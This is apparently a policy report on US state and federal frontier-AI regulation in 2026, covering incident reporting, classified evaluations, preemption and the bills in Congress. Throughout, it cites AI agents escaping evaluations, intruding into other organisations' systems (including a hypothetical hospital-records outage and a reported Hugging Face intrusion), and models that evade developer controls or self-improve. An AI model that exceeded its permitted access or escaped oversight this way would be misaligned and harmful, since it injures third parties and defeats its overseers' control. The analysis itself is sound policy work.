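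That settles the conflict over publication in the federal government's favour, but it doesn't permit the developer to mislead anyone. Both states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer knew of the NSA's finding and still wrote "no evaluation has found a serious cyber risk", the statement would be false, and no redaction clause would protect it. The developer could truthfully write "our own tests found that the safeguards were adequate", but an attorney general could still call that misleading because a reader might take it as a full account of the evidence.

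Security clearances can also limit what staff may tell each other. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider which staff will need clearances. If only two engineers have them, those engineers may not be able to tell the people writing the state report what the NSA found, and the writers could publish a misleading statement in good faith. Both states excuse a statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, but neither act specifies whether that protects a company when its writers didn't know the statement was misleading but its engineers did. A sensible developer would have a lawyer with a clearance read the report before publication.

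State officials would have trouble checking any of this. California's Attorney General has no automatic right to see classified federal information. Starting in 2028, Illinois will entitle auditors to unredacted documents, but the developer still couldn't lawfully show classified material to an auditor who lacks a security clearance.

California's redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, not the confidential summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. Federal secrecy law would still take precedence for those summaries, but the developer would have to rely on that law directly.

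The same problem arises in the EU. The Code of Practice requires developers to give the AI Office a full model report but permits redactions where national security law demands them. A developer would therefore report its own test results to the AI Office and leave out the NSA's. The AI Act's computing threshold is public, so European officials can still tell whether their rules cover the model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this threshold with the classified American benchmark.

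The government could avoid much of this difficulty by not classifying the mere fact that a model has passed the threshold. That fact is hard to keep secret anyway once 20 banks and utilities have received the model because it passed.

### One accident, several reports

On 6 April, the developer knows that its agent has broken into a company in Dublin and taken a hospital's records offline. It has five days to report the breach to the EU's AI Office. It doesn't yet have to report it to California or New York, because a loss of control isn't a critical safety incident in those states until it injures someone.

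The 24-hour emergency duty doesn't help, because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even with the records offline and patients in obvious danger, the developer would have no duty under either state act to warn anyone until the first patient was hurt. A responsible company would still call the hospital, and the records company and the hospital may have their own reporting duties. But the European Commission could have a legal right to be told about the danger in Buffalo before any American authority was.

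After the developer learns of the injury on 8 April, its deadlines depend on different facts.

| Recipient | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | 11 April |
| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Facts that support a reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 11 April |
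| California Office of Emergency Services | "Discovering" the incident | 23 April |

The developer could dispute the last two by arguing that the missing records or a careless nurse, rather than its agent, caused the injury. The argument is weak because it is very foreseeable that someone could get hurt when a hospital loses its patient records. A company might still find it persuasive enough to wait for an investigation, particularly in California, where the time limit runs from discovery.

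A developer that must report in both New York and California can easily manage the different deadlines by writing one report, sending it to New York by 11 April and sending California a copy that day. The New York deadline has drawn the most comment, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats it as a marked departure from California's and describes the act as "another unique state standard". In both states, the report must give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it arose from internal use of the model. The European report must include much more, such as the chain of events and the root cause, but the first version can be incomplete.

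California may forward incident reports to the federal government, and New York may forward them to other government bodies, but reporting to one state doesn't satisfy the duty to report to the other. Neither state has to forward anything, so a developer could file all three reports and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might still receive nothing from any of the recipients.

Duplicate reports carry some legal risk. A developer that writes to New York on the third day of its investigation will get some things wrong, and a plaintiff or regulator may later compare that report with the one sent to California. Both states let developers file amended reports, which should be enough protection for honest mistakes. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the paperwork costs very little compared with the investigation. The missing reports from the two days before anyone was hurt are a more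 serious problem.

### Can a federal standard replace a state report?

California, New York and Illinois all planned for the possibility that the federal government would set its own reporting rules. Each state's act lets a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, which a developer can then follow instead of some or all of the act's requirements.

In California, a developer can satisfy the state's incident-reporting section by meeting a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services must first adopt a regulation designating the federal document, and the developer must declare that it intends to use the federal route. After that, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. If the federal document later becomes weaker than the state's rules, the office must revoke the designation.

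To qualify, the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The three states differ on how much a developer benefits from a qualifying document.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duties that federal compliance can replace | Incident-reporting section | Incident reports | The whole act |
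| Must the federal document require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the developer still send the state a copy of its reports? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

New York therefore defers to federal rules the least, since it would accept a federal form but still require developers to submit it to the state. Illinois defers the most, but its audit condition is demanding because its law requires federal audits to be at least substantially equivalent to its own. In California and New York, developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports.

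A voluntary federal document could qualify in principle. The acts accept guidance documents, which usually don't bind anyone, and California's text covers documents that merely "state" standards. Oddly, if CISA published voluntary guidance on reporting AI incidents and California designated it, a developer that chose the federal route would be legally bound to follow it, and California's Attorney General could seek a penalty if the developer didn't.

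A secret document would be much harder to designate, because state officials would have to read it to decide whether it was equivalent, and developers would have to read it to know what they were agreeing to. The White House's review framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and California could hardly adopt a regulation directing companies to follow a text the public can't see.

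Publishing the framework would probably not be enough. The June order, as the White House published it, covers benchmarks, early access and the choice of partners, but not accident reporting. Unless the unpublished framework adds a duty to report accidents, it fails the first condition. The September accord fails too, because its four layers of control don't include telling the government about an incident. The federal reporting act of 2022 looks closer because it sets a 72-hour deadline, but it requires the victim, not the developer, to report. The Dublin records company and the Buffalo hospital might have to consider that act once its final rule takes effect, but it wouldn't replace the developer's report.

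Under a related clause, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of "frontier model", it must consider thresholds in federal law, guidance and regulations. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The NSA's threshold does badly on both criteria because it's secret and depends on testing a finished or nearly finished model. California couldn't sensibly copy the federal test, but it could adopt a hacking test of its own.

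### Does a promise to the White House become binding?

In the September accord, six companies promised to ensure that their models don't hack in unintended ways. Suppose the developer in the example isn't one of the six but copies that promise into its published framework, along with one to give the government 30 days' access before each launch.

Both promises now have legal force in California and New York, because those states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. When the developer finds on 6 April that its agent has broken into a company in Dublin, it may already have violated SB 53 by breaking the first promise, even though it has nothing to report for another two days. If it had launched after giving officials only ten days' access, it would have broken the second promise too, although the June order does not forbid such a launch.

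The developer could reasonably argue that a sentence about reading one file on a stranger's server is not legally part of its "framework", even if it appears in the same document. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and most unintended hacking is far from catastrophic. The Attorney General would reply that the penalty clause refers to the developer's own framework as a whole, and that courts must read the act liberally. No court has decided this question.

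A developer can also easily change its framework. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A promise to give the government early access therefore binds the developer only while the promise stays in the framework. The developer could apparently drop it, launch a model the next day without showing the government anything, and explain the change a few weeks later. The public explanation would be embarrassing, which is some deterrent.

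State enforcement could also make companies' published promises vaguer, much as it does with promises about securing model weights. A lawyer who knows that California can fine a company for breaking the promise "We will give the government 30 days' access" will recommend "we aim to work with government partners where appropriate" instead, which commits the company to nearly nothing.

A developer can be liable for a promise even if it never appears in the developer's framework. If a developer tells customers that an outside auditor checks all its hacking tests, as the accord envisages, and no auditor exists, the statement could be materially misleading about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that made an honest promise and later failed to keep it isn't liable on this basis.

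In all of these cases, the enforcer is a state attorney general. The White House, which received the promise, couldn't use SB 53 to enforce it. It could get its own remedy by putting the promise into a contract, for example as a condition of selling the model to the Defense Department. Under California's rule, a developer's contract with a federal body prevails where SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with it.

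That clause could matter if a developer joining the federal review signs a nondisclosure agreement covering everything it learns. If the agreement is a contract and forbids a disclosure that SB 53 requires, the agreement overrides SB 53 on that point. A strict conflict should be rare, since a developer can usually redact the secret and publish the rest. But the clause gives companies some reason to welcome a broad nondisclosure agreement, whose terms the public might never learn. The New York State Senate text has no equivalent clause, so a developer in New York would have to argue from federal law.

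### Why an executive order can't repeal SB 53

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Federal law here means the Constitution, statutes, treaties, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. Congress can preempt state law expressly by stating that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption without such a statement if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

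None of these clearly applies in the example. No federal statute forbids the developer from publishing a framework or reporting an accident to New York. Having two deadlines is inconvenient, but a company can obey both laws by meeting the earlier one. The June order and the September accord are not statutes and contain no binding provisions on state law. The main exception is classified information, which a company can't keep secret if it publishes it to satisfy a state.

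President Trump has nevertheless tried to remove state AI laws by other means. His order of 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* lists its main instructions. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and set conditions that could cost those states some of their federal broadband money. It told White House advisers to draft a statute that would override conflicting state laws. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.

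California had the most to lose from the federal effort. It had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought that both SB 53 and New York's act could conflict with the federal effort.

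But an executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. It can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but a judge can strike the law down only on the basis of the Constitution or a statute. A funding condition can make a state law expensive to keep, but the law remains in force until the legislature repeals it. The Federal Communications Commission could issue a regulation that displaces state law only if Congress had given it power over the subject, and its statutes concern telephones, broadcasting and similar services, not the training of AI models. SB 53 exempts whatever federal law preempts, but an order that isn't preemptive law doesn't trigger that exemption.

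In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The defeat showed how little support there was for blocking state laws without a national law to replace them, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed afterwards that the idea of preemption had not gone away. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a statute overriding state laws that unduly burden AI and preventing states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep general powers such as protecting children and preventing fraud. SB 53 regulates development fairly directly, so it would be an obvious target. The recommendations do not change a developer's duties until Congress passes a statute.

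### The Colorado case and the arguments it leaves open

The Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI regulation involved a very different kind of law. In April 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)).

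The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not that the December order had displaced it. The department said the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. SB 53 has no comparable provision, so this argument wouldn't work against it.

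The suit still had an effect. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, and a magistrate judge then shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). In May, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one. Industry had criticized the original for two years, so the federal intervention wasn't the only cause, but a state can evidently lose much of a law even if no court declares it preempted.

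A challenge to the frontier laws would need other arguments. An article on Mondaq predicts that the government will argue that New York's disclosure duties are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. A 2024 federal appeals court ruling gives this argument some support. The court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A judge might likewise see a summary of catastrophic risk as a company's forced opinion on a disputed subject.

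A safety framework is easier to defend because the developer mostly chooses what it contains. A confidential accident report is easier still, because governments routinely require companies to report accidents. SB 53 is also severable, so if a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, the duty to report incidents could survive.

The other argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from excessively burdening interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that proposals in California and New York impose costs far outside those states, and that these costs far outweigh the local benefits. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They are right that developers don't train a separate model for each state, so one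 state's rule on development affects the models used in every state.

The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and the Court held that effects outside a state don't automatically make its law invalid. A frontier developer would have to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit. That would be difficult, especially if one of the developer's agents had just injured a patient in Buffalo, because the law mainly makes large companies publish and follow documents they had often written already.

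### One national rule or several state laws?

The case for a national rule rests on democracy as much as cost. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". If companies must follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, voters in Ohio live under rules they had no part in choosing. Thierer counted almost 50 AI-related laws pending in California and more than 130 AI measures under consideration in New York.

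Those totals cover every kind of AI law, from deepfakes to hiring. The burden from the frontier laws is much smaller because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026) points out that a developer can largely reuse its California framework in New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws and bills also share core priorities with international approaches. The developer in the example needs two American incident reports, but their contents are nearly identical. The burden could grow if more states write their own definitions or New York uses its power to add reporting duties.

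The better argument for a national rule is based on cybersecurity. State officials have no general right to read classified findings, no intelligence on what foreign hackers are doing, and no obvious way to test a model against the NSA's benchmark. Intrusions also cross borders within seconds. A single federal body that received every incident report could notice if agents from three companies had used the same flaw, while California and New York might each see only some of the incidents.

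Supporters of state law reply that no such federal body exists. In *Technology Federalism*, Kohler (2025) described states as "regulators of first resort" where Congress is slow to legislate. When Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. The right-leaning American Enterprise Institute also supports mandated transparency, calling it the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

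In the example, if Congress had preempted the state laws without replacing them, the developer would have no published framework that anyone in the United States could enforce. Its only incident report under an AI law would go to EU regulators. The federal review would have tested whether the model could hack, but the federal government would have had no right to be told that the model had done so.

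A federal statute that kept the same duties would remove most of the reasons for separate state reports. California, New York and Illinois have already specified what they would accept, but there is still no public federal standard that requires developers to report incidents, which is the main gap. States would still have reason to keep the power to enforce such a standard themselves. California sued OpenAI within four months of the Hugging Face intrusion, when no federal agency had publicly brought a case.

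## Should cyber risk have its own rules, and what would the bills in Congress do?

Congress could fill the federal reporting gap with a law about hacking alone or a law about dangerous models in general. Members introduced a bill of each kind on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. The narrow bill would help companies share information about threats to AI security. The general bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put the largest developers under federal oversight. By early December, two tougher general proposals had joined it, and Congress had passed none of them.

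### Why write a law about hacking alone?

Executive Order 14409 already treats cyber risk separately, since its tests cover only hacking skill. Hacking skill is easier to test than most dangers because testers can see whether an exploit opens the target computer. Nobody can safely complete an experiment on whether a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, and testers looking for deception have to guess why a model behaved well. But the hacking tests of 2026 were much better at ranking models than at predicting damage. The relative ease of testing hacking skill is a reason to require the tests, but a general law could require them just as easily.

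A better argument for separate cyber rules is that they could pass sooner. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported in late September that lawmakers were finding little agreement on what to do about AI. A bill that covers every risk gives every opponent something to dislike. The narrow bill had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. It would let AI laboratories and security researchers share information about distillation by foreign adversaries and other threats (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). But the bill would permit sharing without requiring it, so a company that didn't want to tell a victim about its runaway agent could still keep quiet.

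A cyber law could also rely on existing agencies, such as the NSA, which knows how to break into computers, and CISA, which knows how to defend them. The leading general bills would instead set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. But the NSA is an awkward choice because it uses unpatched flaws itself, and neither agency specialises in models that deceive their developers, which matters if an agent tries to escape.

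A narrow law would also burden fewer companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's advice to address demonstrated risks fits this view, because AI agents have already broken into many real systems. But a narrow law would reduce the burden less than it might seem. California's SB 53 already requires large developers in the state to write and follow a framework for all catastrophic risks, and a federal cyber law would not relieve them of that duty unless it also overrode SB 53.

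### Why write one general law?

Supporters of a general law often cite hacking incidents too. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, backed the FRONTIER Act and called the escape of OpenAI's agents "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, attributes Washington's change of mood to Claude Mythos and its cyber capabilities, but favours a general framework for frontier AI safety.

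There is a good reason to write rules that cover more than cyber risk. Mythos's hacking skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, and further gains may improve other dangerous abilities at the same time. If Congress wrote a separate law for each ability, it would need a new one whenever a new danger appeared.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat who also sponsors the narrow security bill. Both bills may be worth passing, but neither would clearly cover an agent that learned to improve itself and then broke into a cloud provider for more computing power. If a single regulator handled both risks, the developer would at least know which agency to contact.

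Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wants binding rules that apply during development, before deployment and after a model is in wide use. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes the group's analyst Nicholas Garcia, who wrote, "The frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails." CSIS sees signs of a consensus on one type of general rule, a duty to implement and publish a safety framework.

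The main weakness of general AI safety laws is that most intrusions do far too little harm to meet their thresholds for catastrophe. A regulator who is also responsible for engineered biological viruses may pay little attention to whether a developer reported a software vulnerability to the two volunteers who maintain a compression library.

Congress could add a few cyber duties with no catastrophe threshold to a general law. A developer would have to notify anyone whose systems its AI agents enter, and report confirmed software flaws to the software's maker. Neither duty depends on predicting a disaster, so neither needs the hard-to-set thresholds that a power to block releases would need. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, supports both kinds of law, sponsoring the narrow security bill and one of the toughest general bills.

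### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

The first large federal proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft (a text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill). Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

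Seven weeks after the draft appeared, its core provisions, on frontier oversight, became a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

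The July bill uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A small model would fall below this threshold even if it were extremely good at hacking.

The bill would add two outside checks on bigger companies, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation. Each large developer would have to hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own published framework. For very large developers, an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

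A company could easily pass the first check and fail the second. If its framework promised one hacking test a year on an outdated network, an auditor could confirm that the test took place, but a competent verifier would object that it was useless. SB 53 requires neither check. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, are closer to the first.

The Commerce Department would set the criteria for licensing verifiers and step in only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

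According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the bill would give an under secretary at Commerce 180 days after it becomes law to open a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers could keep sensitive material from the public but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies. That would fix a gap in SB 53, whose redactions no outsider routinely checks.

The bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess. People could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. If a verifier carelessly approved a weak framework and an AI agent then wiped a hospital's records, the hospital couldn't recover its losses from the verifier.

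Immunity might persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it would leave them accountable mainly to the official who licenses them, because injured people could hardly ever sue. That contradicts one of the main arguments for using private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes their use, praised the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases.

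Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose policy staff have asked Congress for mandatory tests, welcomed the July bill as an advance on the earlier draft but called for critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, which has lost its best-known Republican, Obernolte. He is still talking to her but has not formally joined the new version.

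### Three bills and who can say no

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare Trahan's revision with the two proposals that appeared that week, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
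|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Power to stop a release | Government may block a dangerous model | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block them | No release without approval |
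| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revision of the July bill | Discussion draft | New Senate bill |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The bill would also legally require developers to get approval, which they don't need today.

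FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on what the verifiers accept.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, draft text on 2 December. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them, even for internal use only.

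The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the resources the developer puts into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No cyber-only law would contain such a power, but the power could affect hacking more than many cyber rules would, because models' hacking skill has grown along with their general ability.

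Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections, and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. All three bills would therefore add federal duties without removing California's or New York's. A developer could have to file a third American incident report, unless the states judged the federal rules strict enough to replace their own.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under each bill

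OpenAI didn't plan to release the internal research model that did most of the damage in July, so MONITOR's main control, approval before release, would have come too late or not at all. FRONTIER might have helped indirectly, because a good verifier could have rejected a framework that let agents with hacking skills reach outside networks during tests.

Of the bills, SAFE best fits this incident because it covers internal deployment and would place government staff on site at the company. An evaluator who saw the agents take over one of OpenAI's internal systems on 4 July could have objected before the company resumed its hacking tests three days later. But the agents escaped during an evaluation, so any law that requires more evaluations should set containment standards for both the government's tests and the company's.

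SAFE's liability rules would make the biggest difference after an incident. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Lack of intent, the main obstacle to a hacking prosecution, would therefore trigger liability under this rule. Hugging Face also might no longer have to prove that OpenAI was careless, depending on how the final text defines the liability standard.

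Congress would still need to specify which losses a liability rule covers. If the rule covered only injury and property damage, the victim of a typical cyber break-in would recover very little, because the losses are mostly financial.

A blueprint from OpenAI would have CAISI test models but not let it block them. In assessing the blueprint, Institute for Security and Technology (2026) considers liability for severe harm the part of a federal scheme that gives the other duties consequences. It criticizes the blueprint for stating the liability principle in one line and leaving others to turn it into a usable standard.

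### Government testers or private ones?

In the same critique, the institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team could run the assessments faster and more independently than private assessors, whose market would have to start from scratch.

The small number of laboratories also makes the conflict of interest worse. A verifier with five potential customers could lose a fifth of its market by failing one model, while an accounting firm that loses a client for being too strict has thousands of others. FRONTIER's licences would help, since Commerce could withdraw one from a verifier that approved everything, but it would need good evidence that the verifier had been lax.

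A required government test does little good if the agency lacks the staff to keep up with new models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s, so the idea of officials working inside a company is well established. But reactors, unlike AI models, don't change much from month to month, and an agency inspecting AI companies would have to hire people who could earn several times as much working for those companies.

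### Anthropic's draft and its revision

Anthropic wrote its own bill and showed it privately to lawmakers. Politico obtained a copy in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises how the government could stop a model:

1. A laboratory hires evaluators who have registered with the Commerce Department. It may pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.
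2. The evaluators assess the laboratory and its frontier models periodically.
3. If they find an imminent risk of a listed kind, they tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
4. Commerce can then seek to block the model. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, explains that it would have to ask a judge.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

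The "imminent" requirement could be very hard to meet in a cyber case. When a company releases a model that writes exploits, the harm comes later, from unidentified criminals attacking unknown targets. Commerce could show the judge that the model completed a test network in all 12 attempts, but not that someone would use it to cause $1 billion of damage next month. Attacks closely directed by humans would be even harder to include if the draft follows SB 53's full definition of a cyberattack, as Politico's comparison with California law suggests it might.

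In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The argument has some merit, because Commerce restricted Fable in June with only a letter and no judge. But that letter gave few specifics and cut off harmless users too. A judge would make the government produce evidence, which would benefit customers as well as Anthropic. The main problem with the draft is how much risk the government must show before it can act. Congress could keep the judge and lower that threshold, or allow a short emergency order while the court considers the case.

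Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected sensible proposals it had openly advocated since June. AI safety advocates were angry, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to revise the draft.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then proposed much more in a November essay. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the draft Anthropic had circulated a month earlier, though an essay, unlike a law, does not bind Anthropic.

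### Would large companies write the rules for themselves?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. An established company can benefit from strict rules if it can afford to comply and its rivals can't. Neely's related objection to the October draft is that a company writing its own test will tend to write one it can pass. He also gives Anthropic some credit, because a test that a court can enforce is more useful than voluntary principles.

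Regulatory capture is a real danger, but its different forms need different remedies. Congress can address concerns about cost by exempting smaller companies, and the July FRONTIER bill requires outside checks only for large ones. If the concern is weak thresholds, Congress can publish drafts early so that critics can challenge them. Public criticism worked on Anthropic's draft within days of the leak. Keeping the current arrangement wouldn't prevent capture, since three of the largest developers reviewed the government's August framework before the public could read any of it.

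### Can Congress move fast enough?

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026) described a Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws.

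By 15 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

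Even if Congress acted quickly, a kill switch of any kind would help only when somebody knew that a model needed stopping. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had escaped in July. A developer also can't switch off weights that other people have already downloaded.

The House was no quicker than the Senate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was introduced seven weeks after its discussion draft but was still in committee in September.

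Freedman proposes keeping technical detail out of the statute and letting verifiers update their methods. SAFE would let officials set and revise the standards. Both approaches are better than writing a hacking score into law, because the score would soon be out of date. But neither gets the first rules in place faster. Most of SAFE's measures wouldn't apply until 18 months after it became law. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, then about a year before the testing rules began, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as the best one available when SAFE was signed.

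Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Congress could bring other duties forward too. A new testing agency takes time to build, but companies don't need 18 months to start notifying victims.

### What would happen to open-weight models?

The July FRONTIER definition could treat people who adapt other developers' models as frontier developers. It counts both the original training and later substantial modifications towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a start-up downloads a model trained with just over that amount and substantially retrains it to find flaws in hospital software, the result exceeds the threshold, even though the start-up supplied only a tiny share of the computation. The start-up would become a frontier developer if it counted as having "trained" the model. Congress could settle this by counting only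 the computation that each company performs or pays for.

Liability is a bigger worry for developers that publish weights, because they can't control what others do with them. If SAFE's rule on unintended actions made such a developer liable for whatever a stranger's agent did, it might stop publishing, which would hurt defenders too. A narrower rule could make developers liable for agents they operate, and whoever runs a downloaded model responsible for that copy.

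The case for testing models before publication is much stronger, but a power to block publication would have limited reach. The US government could stop an American company from releasing a model's weights, but Moonshot could publish a similar Kimi model from China the following month. Officials would have to decide whether giving defenders a few more months is worth losing an American open model.

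### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control on 3 January. Every bill the outgoing Congress hasn't passed by then, including FRONTIER, will lapse. Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE sponsors can reintroduce their proposals, which would have to start again in committee.

Democratic leaders will then decide which AI bills get hearings and floor votes. Committee chairs can also issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement. Hashim and colleagues expect many more subpoenas in the inquiry into Nvidia's chip sales. A chair could also subpoena the unpublished review framework, or any evaluation behind the June letter to Anthropic, and examine the classified parts in a closed session. Congress also controls CAISI's budget, though spending bills need the president's signature.

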